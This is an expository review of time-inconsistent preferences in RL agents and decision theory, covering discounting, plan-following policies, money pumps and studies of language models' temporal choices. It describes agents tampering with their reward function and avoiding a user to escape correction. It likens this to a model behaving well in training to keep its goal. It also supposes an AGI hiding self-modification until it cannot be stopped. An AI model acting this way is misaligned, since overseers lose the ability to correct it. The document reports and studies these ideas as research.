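Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave two reasons a future pleasure might be weighted differently. Champagne on September 26 might matter more to him because it is his birthday, or less because September is far away. Only the weight based on distance changes as the day approaches. Strotz proved that when discounting depends only on distance, people who keep reconsidering their plans will stick to them only if they discount at a constant rate. This is exponential discounting, which is what gamma produces.

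*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if, at every age, it gives the remaining dates the same relative weights as it did at the start. This allows alternatives to exponential discounting, such as a fixed lifetime, where the agent counts every reward equally up to a set date and ignores everything after it. An undiscounted episode that ends at a set step has this form.

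An agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead is inconsistent, because the end of its plan moves forward with each step. Suppose it can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next one, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 later and waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it continues this way forever, collecting nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would take the 3/4, and one with a fixed lifetime of ten steps would wait until the last step and take 10/11.

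Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, but they rarely seem to get stuck like this. Lattimore and Hutter presume that most games don't have rewards of this kind. They also prove that small inconsistencies do little harm. The loss, judged by the agent's original preferences, has a limit that depends on how much its discount weights shift over time, so rounding errors in gamma won't make an agent procrastinate forever.

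Hyperbolic weights can also arise from sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes a reward that might disappear at a constant but unknown rate. If the reward's chance of surviving each step, gamma, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, its average chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + t).

An agent that discounts for this reason should become more patient as time passes, because a reward that has survived so far is probably safer than the agent first estimated. At the start, the gym agent would put the reward's chance of surviving one step at 1/2 and two steps at 1/3. Once the reward has survived the first step, the agent should put its chance of surviving the next at 2/3. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30 × 2/3 = 4, and the agent carries out its plan. Its preferences reverse only if it restarts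 its discounting at every step, as though it had learned nothing from the reward's survival.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated policies

When preferences reverse, the best policy depends on which of the agent's preferences count. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy:

| Policy | How the agent plans | What it does in the gym example | Value judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the preferences it had at the start | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
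| Naive | Makes the best plan by its current preferences and assumes it will stick to it | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its own later choices and does the best it can given those | Goes home without buying | 0 |

The sophisticated agent works backwards. It sees that it would not exercise after buying a membership, so the membership would only cost it 1, and it doesn't buy one. It avoids the naive agent's waste but also misses the benefits of exercise.

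The agent could do better by committing itself in advance. Strotz opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In the gym example, the agent could sign a contract that fines it 2 for going home after buying. Going home would then be worth −2 and exercising −1, so it would exercise and never pay the fine. The plan would again be worth 1 when judged at the start.

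With exponential discounting, the three kinds of policy are the same, and each is an optimal policy, so designers who use a constant gamma never have to choose between them.

### Choosing a policy for a learning algorithm

Standard learning algorithms estimate a single value for each state, however long the agent took to get there. This works with exponential discounting because waiting multiplies the value of every option by the same number. But with hyperbolic discounting, the best action can depend on how much time has passed.

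Fedus and co-authors (2019) trained agents with hyperbolic discounting by learning values for many exponential discount factors and combining them. Schultheis and colleagues object that the resulting policy can't represent preference reversals because it ignores elapsed time. Someone deciding today might prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but prefer $1.10 in a year and a day to $1 in a year. A policy that ignores elapsed time must make the same choice on both dates. Moghimi and colleagues add that the objective behind this policy "resets at every time step", so the policy may not be optimal for any single goal. In the gym example, an agent trained this way would buy the membership and then go home, like the naive agent.

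Moghimi and colleagues' own method gives the agent a clock and discounts each step by the ratio between successive weights. For 1/(1 + t), this ratio is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 10/11 at the tenth. After buying, the gym agent would follow through and exercise, just as it would if it had learned from the reward's survival. The resulting policy is resolute and serves the preferences the agent has at the start.

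Both approaches were tested on 50 Atari video games with the same hyperbolic discounting. The resolute agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It kept a considerable advantage over a version that could see the clock but still had the objective that resets, so seeing the clock doesn't explain the gain. There were three training runs per game, each a fifth of the usual length. The comparison shows that agents with hyperbolic discounting learn better from a consistent objective, but it doesn't show that designers should prefer hyperbolic discounting to a constant gamma.

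Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, train sophisticated agents instead. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and look for a plan that no player would have reason to abandon. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. They argue that an agent acting on someone's behalf should stay open to re-evaluating its plan, and that a plan fixed at the start can become less and less suitable as events diverge from the agent's expectations.

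That second argument is weaker than it looks, because a resolute policy can respond to anything the agent observes, as long as it judges the options by the original preferences. It doesn't have to follow a list of actions fixed in advance. Lesmana and Pun also point out that resolute policies are hard to compute in general, but giving the agent a clock largely solves this when discounting is the only source of inconsistency. We still have to decide whose preferences should count, much as we have to decide whether to serve Bob as he was before or after he saw the conspiracy content.

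### When someone may change the agent's reward function

Preferences can also change because a developer corrects the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by walking over certain squares. An ordinary agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

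Designers can remove an agent's direct incentive to rewrite its reward function by having it judge all future outcomes by the function it has now. But if the user corrects the function to favor diamonds over rocks, the agent's preferences change, and it may remove the rocks it has just delivered to make room for diamonds. The agent is time-inconsistent even though it doesn't discount future rewards.

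If such an agent takes the possible change into account when it plans, it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. That is a bad outcome by its current reward function, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it ignores the possible change, it plans as though it will always want rocks. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it when it passes, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

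These two agents resemble the sophisticated and naive agents in the gym example. The naive agent there lost a membership fee because it failed to predict its own later choices. In the rocks and diamonds example, the same failure lets the user correct the agent. A model that behaves well in training so that training won't change its goal is reasoning like the agent that avoids the user.

The results assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly and that it rates the state of the world rather than the reward function itself. If other agents could read an agent's reward function, for example, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate. The results for agents that plan around the change also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, such an agent might tamper with the function just to learn from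 the user's reaction.

Ignoring possible changes also has drawbacks, because the agent does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents and doesn't seek corrections. Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent treats what the user tells it as evidence about the reward function the user intended. This agent does seek corrections, and in the example it goes to the user as soon as possible. But if it has a poor model of how users give feedback, it may dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

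The training method may affect which kind of agent a developer gets. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard methods. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that take changes into account. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available next action, may produce agents that ignore them. These findings don't carry over easily to language models, which usually have no explicit reward function to use when they act.

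### Would advanced AI have time-inconsistent preferences?

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's, could well be time-inconsistent. Economists usually count people as rational if their preferences at a given moment are complete and coherent and they act on them, even if their future selves would disagree. If an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, Miller and Yampolskiy expect them to be time-inconsistent, because almost every way of discounting the future is. If it took its preferences from people, it might inherit their inconsistency.

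The argument from the number of possible discount functions is weak because it leaves out how likely training is to produce each one. Training also discourages some reversals. In an undiscounted episode, buying the membership and going home earns −1, while going straight home earns 0 and the full plan earns 13. An agent that kept abandoning its plans would lose reward, so training would make this behaviour less common. Training has no such effect on plans that extend beyond the episode, so an agent could be consistent over two hours but not over a year.

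The argument from human preferences is stronger for language models because they learn from text written by people who procrastinate. But researchers would need to measure whether the models discount future rewards as people do.

An AGI that noticed the problem might fix it, since other agents could exploit its reversals and its future self would undo its plans. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest it could replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since it made the change. If the gym agent did this at the start, it would become a resolute agent. One step later, exercising would be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so it would exercise.

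Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences alone. Its developers might have prevented it from changing them, or it might dislike changing them. It might find another way to control its future self, such as limiting that self's intelligence or information. It might also hide its ability to modify itself until people could no longer stop it. Their more exotic reasons include the effect of near-light-speed travel on an agent's clock. All of this is conjecture about a system that deliberately manages its own preferences, and they offer no experiments.

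One recommendation is that developers give an AGI time-consistent preferences if they can, because this would somewhat simplify alignment. The system's plans would be easier to predict, but the system would be no easier to correct, because an agent that discounts exponentially can still avoid the user who would change its reward function.

### Learning what inconsistent people want

To serve a developer's long-term intent, an agent has to learn what that intent is, and people's choices can be a poor guide. Suppose a developer decides every Monday to have the billing service's tax rates moved into a single table, but every Friday accepts another quick patch instead. An agent that learned only from accepted work would conclude that the developer wants patches.

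Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best option apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) also allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In its examples, simulated people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

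In one test, the program was given three trips, in which a person ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A program that assumed consistent preferences concluded that the person preferred donuts and treated the visit to the cafe as an error. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the cafe, which is weak evidence that people generally make this inference.

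In another test, people wrote their own explanations for Alice's or Beth's route without knowing what either of them usually liked or knew. Both the program and the people rated temptation as less likely than some other explanations, such as Alice not knowing about a closer donut shop or Beth heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. A single choice often fits several combinations of preferences and beliefs. Evans and colleagues also judged their program against other people's guesses, which can be wrong about what someone values.

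More observations of the same kind won't always settle the matter. The gym example can be extended to two people who discount by 1/(1 + t), plan naively and want quite different things:

| | Person who wants to be fit | Person who likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, judged at the start | 1 | 1 |
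| Value of exercising, judged after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising after buying, with gamma at 0.9 | 11 | −1 |

Both people tend to buy the membership and go home. Even if they sometimes choose at random, they make the same errors equally often, because the values they compare are identical. An assistant that planned more patiently, with gamma at 0.9, should get the first person to the gym and leave the second alone, but it couldn't tell which was which however long it watched them.

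Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Suppose a person discounts future reward with one function, and an assistant that observes them plans on their behalf with another. If the two functions give different weights to some delay that can occur, there is an environment where every possible reward function has a counterpart (Theorem 8). The counterpart produces the same behaviour in the person but calls for different behaviour from the assistant.

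Theorem 9 extends this to nearly every environment, as long as the person and the assistant give different weights to a reward one step away. A person who discounts by 1/(1 + t) gives that reward a weight of 1/2, so Theorem 9 applies to any assistant with a constant gamma other than 0.5. If gamma is 0.5, Theorem 8 still applies, because the person gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/3 and the assistant gives it 1/4.

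The theorems also apply to a person whose preferences are consistent, for example if the person has a gamma of 0.8 and the assistant plans with 0.99. Choices made with a short horizon may therefore not be enough to determine what the same person would want over a longer one.

The results cover only tasks of bounded length and people who follow one of three models: resolute, naive or sophisticated choice with random errors. They show that doubles exist, but don't measure how often one would mislead an assistant or how much harm this would do. They also consider behaviour alone, whereas an assistant could ask whether the person wants to be fit, or rule out the odder reward functions by assuming that few people enjoy paying for a gym they don't use. Evans and colleagues' program relies on such assumptions to choose between explanations.

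### Combining different discount rates

An agent may have to serve several people, or several aims of one developer, each with its own discount factor. The average of two exponential discount functions with different factors isn't exponential. If one person's factor is 0.9 and another's is 0.5, the average weight on a reward one step away is 0.7. An exponential function would then give a weight of 0.7² = 0.49 at two steps, but the average is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. For any factors a and b, the difference is ((a − b)/2)², which is zero only if a and b are equal. Each further step reduces the average weight by a smaller proportion, as in hyperbolic discounting. By Strotz's result, an agent that reapplied this average at every step could therefore reverse its preferences.

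*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses at each step between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted values of work and play gives 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing once and then always working, 3.18 for playing twice first, and 1.00 for always playing. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but the next day it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up always playing, the worst of the four plans, even though its desires for work and for play are each consistent over time.

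Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such preferences avoids the problem in general. He assumes that the combined preferences follow the standard axioms of expected utility and stay consistent over time, and that the agent takes every party into account and is indifferent between two options whenever all the parties are. These assumptions force the combined value to be a sum with fixed weights and the combined discount factor to equal every party's own factor, which is impossible if the parties' factors differ.

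The agent can avoid this reversal by letting the weights depend on what has happened. At each step, it multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Playing once more before working is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, and working straight away is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent is now resolute and works as planned.

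This solution steadily shifts weight to the more patient party. After ten steps, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play ((0.9/0.5)^10). If the two interests belonged to different people, the impatient person would soon have almost no influence, even if they cared as much about each new day as they had about the first. The agent would also follow the parties' original preferences forever, even if they later wanted something else.

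Pitis therefore proposes letting the influence of past preferences fade gradually. In one example, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards an occasional break. If it keeps its original preferences forever, it plays once and then always works, which is worth 3.20 by those preferences. If it keeps 90% of the old weights at each step and takes the rest from its current preferences, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is still worth 3.105 by the original preferences, so the agent gives up only about 3% of the first plan's value to be able to change. How quickly the old preferences should fade is a value judgement.

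## Do language models show stable preferences about time?

Miller and Yampolskiy thought that an AI that took its preferences from people might also discount future rewards inconsistently, as people do. Psychologists measure discounting by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Researchers have asked language models the same questions.

### Fitting a discount rate to answers

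One standard version is a questionnaire with 27 such choices, which Kirby and co-authors used in 1999 to compare heroin patients with other adults. It assumes hyperbolic discounting, so an amount A that arrives after D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

today. The discount rate k measures impatience, and a payment loses half its value after 1/k days. Suppose the choice is between $50 today and $80 in 60 days. The two are worth the same if k is (80/50 − 1)/60 = 0.01, so someone with a higher k should take the $50 and someone with a lower k should wait. Each of the 27 questions has its own break-even rate. The researcher tries many values of k and keeps the one that agrees with the most answers. For ordinary adults k was about 0.013, and for heroin patients about 0.025.

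In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The fitted discount rate, k, was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B and versions of Claude and Gemini. At a rate of 0.0016, a payment loses half its value when delayed by 625 days, compared with 77 days for a person. But the prompt told the Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so k may describe how a model plays such a person.

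A second method produced different results. The researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model switched its answer. Each switch gives its own value of k.

| Model and way of answering | k from the questionnaire | Questions where the model switched | Median k at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one-word answer | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
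| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | – | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, one-word answer | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | – | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |

By this measure Qwen3-4B is less patient than people, although the questionnaire made it look about five times as patient. Its values of k ranged as high as 0.657, whereas a model with one stable discount rate would switch at roughly the same k every time. The medians exclude questions where a model never switched, which were most of the questions for Qwen3-8B.

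Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B switch its answer on far fewer questions and Qwen3-8B on more. Qwen3-4B repeated stock phrases about immediate access to money and turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. When Qwen3-8B was told to play a heroin user in treatment, it reasoned about recovery and self-control and chose the later sum in 22 of the original 27 questions, whereas real patients tend to choose the earlier one. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once.

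The reasoning didn't always match the answer either. Playing the heroin user, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose the later payment when it rose to $925. Its written reasons were nearly identical in both cases and argued for taking the money today.

### Choices that fit no discount function

The fitting procedure returns a k for any set of answers. A model that always picked the later sum would get a very low k and near-perfect agreement, even if it ignored the amounts and the dates. A useful first check is therefore whether a model's choices shift in the right direction when the delays and amounts change.

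Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this with delays of up to six months. They fitted the probability of choosing the later sum as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where d is the delay, r is the premium (the percentage by which the later sum is larger), and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Anyone who discounts the future should have a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, whatever the shape of their discounting. A longer wait then requires a larger premium.

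Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on required less compensation for longer delays, the reverse of the expected pattern. This is like asking for 40% extra to wait two weeks but only 20% extra to wait three months. Most of the other models, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, also failed to show the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, though it required different premiums when reasoning was switched on. Reasoning generally made models obey basic rules of rational choice more often, but it did not fix their choices about time. The test covered only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better.

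The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's choices change between future-oriented and present-oriented prompts, which they call the Manipulability of Time Orientation. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options under future-oriented prompts, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. Models that handled the prompts correctly also tended to favour the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

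Mazyaki and colleagues consider manipulability useful because an assistant should be able to serve both a saver and someone who needs cash this week. But it is a problem for a developer who wants to know what the model itself prefers. If one sentence in the prompt changes the choice, the test has mostly measured how well the model follows instructions.

### Choosing what can arrive before a deadline

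Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Most prompts stated a time horizon and asked for the option with the greatest benefit within it. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so the larger sum is the wrong answer however patient the model is. The researchers varied the horizon, the larger sum, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the scenario, which gave 960 prompts for each model.

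Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without reasoning first. It chose the sum that couldn't arrive in time in 47% of cases with a one-year horizon, 50% with two years and 53% with five. Although these rates are close to chance, the model nearly always took whichever option came first, so swapping the two options changed its answer at least 94% of the time. It made no mistakes when the horizon exactly matched one of the payment dates, six months or ten years.

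Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models used a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early payment", because they went from almost never taking the later payment to almost always taking it at exactly ten years. But correct reasoning would produce the same jump, since the later payment arrives at ten years. Their better evidence is that the order of the options began to affect the smaller Claude models' choices at horizons of 20 and 50 years, even though both payments arrive in time and the later one is much larger. Changing the payment dates would test the explanation directly. If the later payment arrived after four years and the horizon was five, a model using the crude rule would wrongly take the early payment.

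The order of the options can also make a model appear to have a preference. When the prompt gave no horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared mildly patient, choosing the ten-year sum 55% of the time, but it chose that sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year sum more than 90% of the time in either position, so its preference for the larger, later sum was at least stable when the order changed. It also responded to the amount, choosing $100,000 in 81% of cases and the two larger sums every time.

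### Finding and shifting the preference inside a model

Unstable answers could still come from an identifiable mechanism, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for one in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. One of their methods was activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one prompt into its processing of another and see whether the answer changes. Two of their prompts differed only in a sentence stating a time horizon of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months when the prompt included that sentence and $500,000 in ten years when it didn't. Copying the state from the prompt with the sentence into the one without it had little effect at layer 20, but by layer 24 it was enough to switch the choice completely.

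Four methods all indicate that the preference depends on layers 17 to 35, with an especially strong effect at layer 24. That range covers about half of the model's 36 layers, so it locates the preference only roughly. The same layers carry information about whether a chain of arithmetic contains errors, so they aren't specific to time.

To shift the preference, the researchers took the average difference between the model's internal states for long-term and short-term answers, and added a multiple of it while the model ran. At the best setting, long-term text became about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term text, averaged per token. This worked best at layers 19 to 22, but the researchers could read the model's orientation most accurately (99.2%) from layer 26. The layer where information about time is easiest to read is therefore not necessarily the best one for changing the model's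 behaviour.

They also steered the model's answers to 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on in a major organisational challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from −10 (short-term) to 10 (long-term). Steering moved the average score by up to 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 points towards the short term, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. Answers steered towards the long term mentioned resilience more, while those steered towards the short term mentioned urgent first steps more. Steering changed the advice the model wrote, but an agent could write about resilience and still copy a tax rate into forty places.

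### Do preferences become coherent as models grow?

Most of the failures so far come from small models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have increasingly coherent preferences. Their test covered far more than money. They had 23 models choose between paired outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

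They then looked for a single scale of value that would explain each model's choices. The method gives every outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which allows for inconsistent answers, and predicts that

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. The predictions became more accurate as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

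To measure discounting, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the later amount that was worth as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $1,250 after a year, the weight on money a year away is 0.8. GPT-4o's discount weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit got better and the exponential fit got worse.

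Mazeika and colleagues infer that large models put considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how steep it is. A hyperbolic discounter with k at 1 per month gives money five years away a weight of about 0.016, while an exponential discounter with a monthly gamma of 0.99 gives it about 0.55. They also excluded models with inconsistent discount curves from the main analysis, so the result describes the shape of discounting only among the remaining models. Because one option was always money now, the test couldn't show whether a model's preference between two later dates reverses as those dates approach.

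Mazeika and colleagues also had models rate futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models rated these futures lower when the original preference was strong. This could matter for correcting them, though the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Averages, noise and more than one ranking

Combining answers from both orderings of the options hides a problem that the deadline test exposed. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time, so the fitted utilities make it look indifferent between them. That summary is reasonable if the order is just noise, but an agent sees its options in one order and acts on that. *Style over Story* (2025), a study of the stories language models prefer, cites several earlier findings that small changes in wording or position can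 shift a model's apparent preferences.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the idea of a single ranking more directly. Methods like the one in Utility Engineering treat inconsistent choices as random noise around one underlying order. The paper compared the inconsistency such noise could produce with the inconsistency in models' actual choices. The models were inconsistent in ways that noise didn't explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same, so better wording or more averaging would not remove the inconsistency. The alternative, as the title indicates, is that a model draws on several rankings.

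By contrast, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven recent models in four areas, such as countries and policies, and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The two results are compatible. One ranking can predict most choices, particularly between outcomes that are far apart, while the remaining errors, which matter for close choices, follow a pattern that a second ranking would explain.

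Models show a different kind of inconsistency when they estimate what a person wants, which an agent has to do to serve its developer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The models' estimates weren't consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. If an agent asked a model how much its developer would pay for maintainable code, the answer might therefore depend on how the agent asked.

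### From answers about money to work on a long task

Even a perfectly stable k would be little evidence about the discounting used in training, where gamma is usually 1. The questionnaire's delays are days described in the prompt, whereas gamma applies to tokens or turns, and there is no way to convert between them. A model trained with gamma at 1 could still prefer $50 today to $80 in 60 days because its training data includes a great deal of human writing about cash, inflation and opportunity cost.

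It is also unclear how far such answers carry over to behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether they chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so in a little over 60% of cases. That is well above chance if there are many options, but the models were still only answering questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its well-fitting rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between what the models preferred and what they did.

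Neither kind of test lasts long enough to show whether an agent keeps to a goal. Arike and co-authors (2025) studied this directly by giving agents a goal in their instructions and then pressuring them towards a competing one. Every model they tested drifted to some degree. The best, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the text got longer, agents became more likely to continue patterns from earlier in it, and this tendency was associated with drift. This suggests that an agent can lose its goal without coming to prefer another one.

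This measures persistence better than a questionnaire does, but 100,000 tokens is only about what DeepSeek-R1 writes for four or five hard competition problems, and a month of work would produce far more. An agent also doesn't need preferences about time to follow an assigned goal for a month, and one that would wait ten years for $500,000 could still lose track of its goal in an afternoon. The developer of the billing service would learn more by checking whether the agent still builds a single tax table several hundred thousand tokens after the request for lasting code.

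## Does decision theory apply to a system without a persistent preference?

Decision theory is about what an agent should do, given what it wants and believes. Economists and philosophers developed it for people, whose aims mostly last from one week to the next. A language model may choose differently when the order of two options is reversed, and an agent can lose track of its goal during a long task, so there may be no stable preference to apply the theory to.

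The standard version is expected utility theory. It concerns preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, bases it on four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
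| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into X and Y doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, some utility function u gives every outcome o a number, and the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility:

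EU(X) = Σ p_X(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under prospect X. Suppose a developer's utility is 1 for a billing service that works all year, 0.6 for one that works until the tax rates change in January, and 0 for one that never works. A design with a 70% chance of working all year and a 30% chance of never working scores 0.7, so the developer should choose it over one that is certain to last until January. Anyone who knows these three numbers can predict the developer's choice between any other mixtures of the same outcomes.

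The axioms constrain what an agent prefers at one moment, and none of them refers to time. Advice about a plan lasting several weeks also requires the assumption that the agent will still have those preferences at the end. Gustafsson makes this assumption explicitly and holds preferences constant in every example.

The axioms also leave open what the utility function is about. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These trades seem to violate transitivity if the outcomes are just the three fruits, but they may not if the agent likes bananas at noon, carrots at one o'clock and apples at two. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, any behaviour maximises some utility function. To avoid this, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to care about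 the difference. To apply this to a trained model, we must judge which differences it could sensibly care about.

### Paying twice to end where you began

Suppose an agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t) and holds a voucher for 10 units on day 10. On day 0 a trader offers to exchange it for a voucher for 15 units on day 12. The agent values its own voucher at 10/11, or about 0.91, and the other at 15/13, or about 1.15, so it would pay a fee of 0.2 for the exchange. On day 10 the trader returns and offers to reverse it. The choice is now between 10 and 15/3 = 5, so the agent would willingly pay a fee of 4. It ends with the voucher it started with and is 4.2 units poorer. (The preference flips on day 7, when both vouchers are worth 2.5.)

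An agent that foresees its own reversal refuses the first exchange and loses nothing, but foresight doesn't protect it from every trader. Suppose it already holds the voucher for 15 and knows that on day 10 a trader will offer 10 units for it, for a fee of 1. It expects to accept and end up with 9 units on day 10, which are worth 0.82 today, whereas keeping the voucher would be worth 1.15. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.33 today to make the trader stay away, even though it could keep the voucher for free by refusing the offer on day 10.

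Gustafsson uses the same device against preferences that run in a circle. A professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays so much more. The professor already has an offer of the full professorship, and the dean proposes to confirm it at once for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the professor refuses that, a free choice between the assistant post and the full one. Reasoning backwards, the professor sees that they would choose the assistant post at the last stage. They would therefore accept the associate post at the second stage, since they prefer it to the assistant post. Because they prefer the full professorship to the associate post, they pay $20 at the first stage for the post they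 had already been offered.

The professor loses because three preferences held at the same time together guarantee a loss. The voucher holder's preferences are consistent with one another on day 0 and again on day 10, and the loss comes from the change in between. Gustafsson's arguments hold preferences constant, so they don't show that the voucher holder is irrational. A money-pump argument can show that someone's preferences at one time are inconsistent, but it can't show that preferences ought to last, because one of its premises is that they do.

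Another possible defence is commitment. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that a rational agent can be resolute and carry out the plan it adopted at the start, which here means keeping the voucher for 15. Gustafsson examines six versions of this idea and rejects them all. An agent that follows a plan against its present preferences is choosing what it considers worse. If adopting the plan changes those preferences, the original ones apparently needed changing, which concedes the argument. If adopting it makes deviation impossible, the agent could bind itself on day 0, an option the original problem didn't include. If the agent values keeping to plans for its own sake, Gustafsson sees no reason why a past decision should matter once its purpose has gone.

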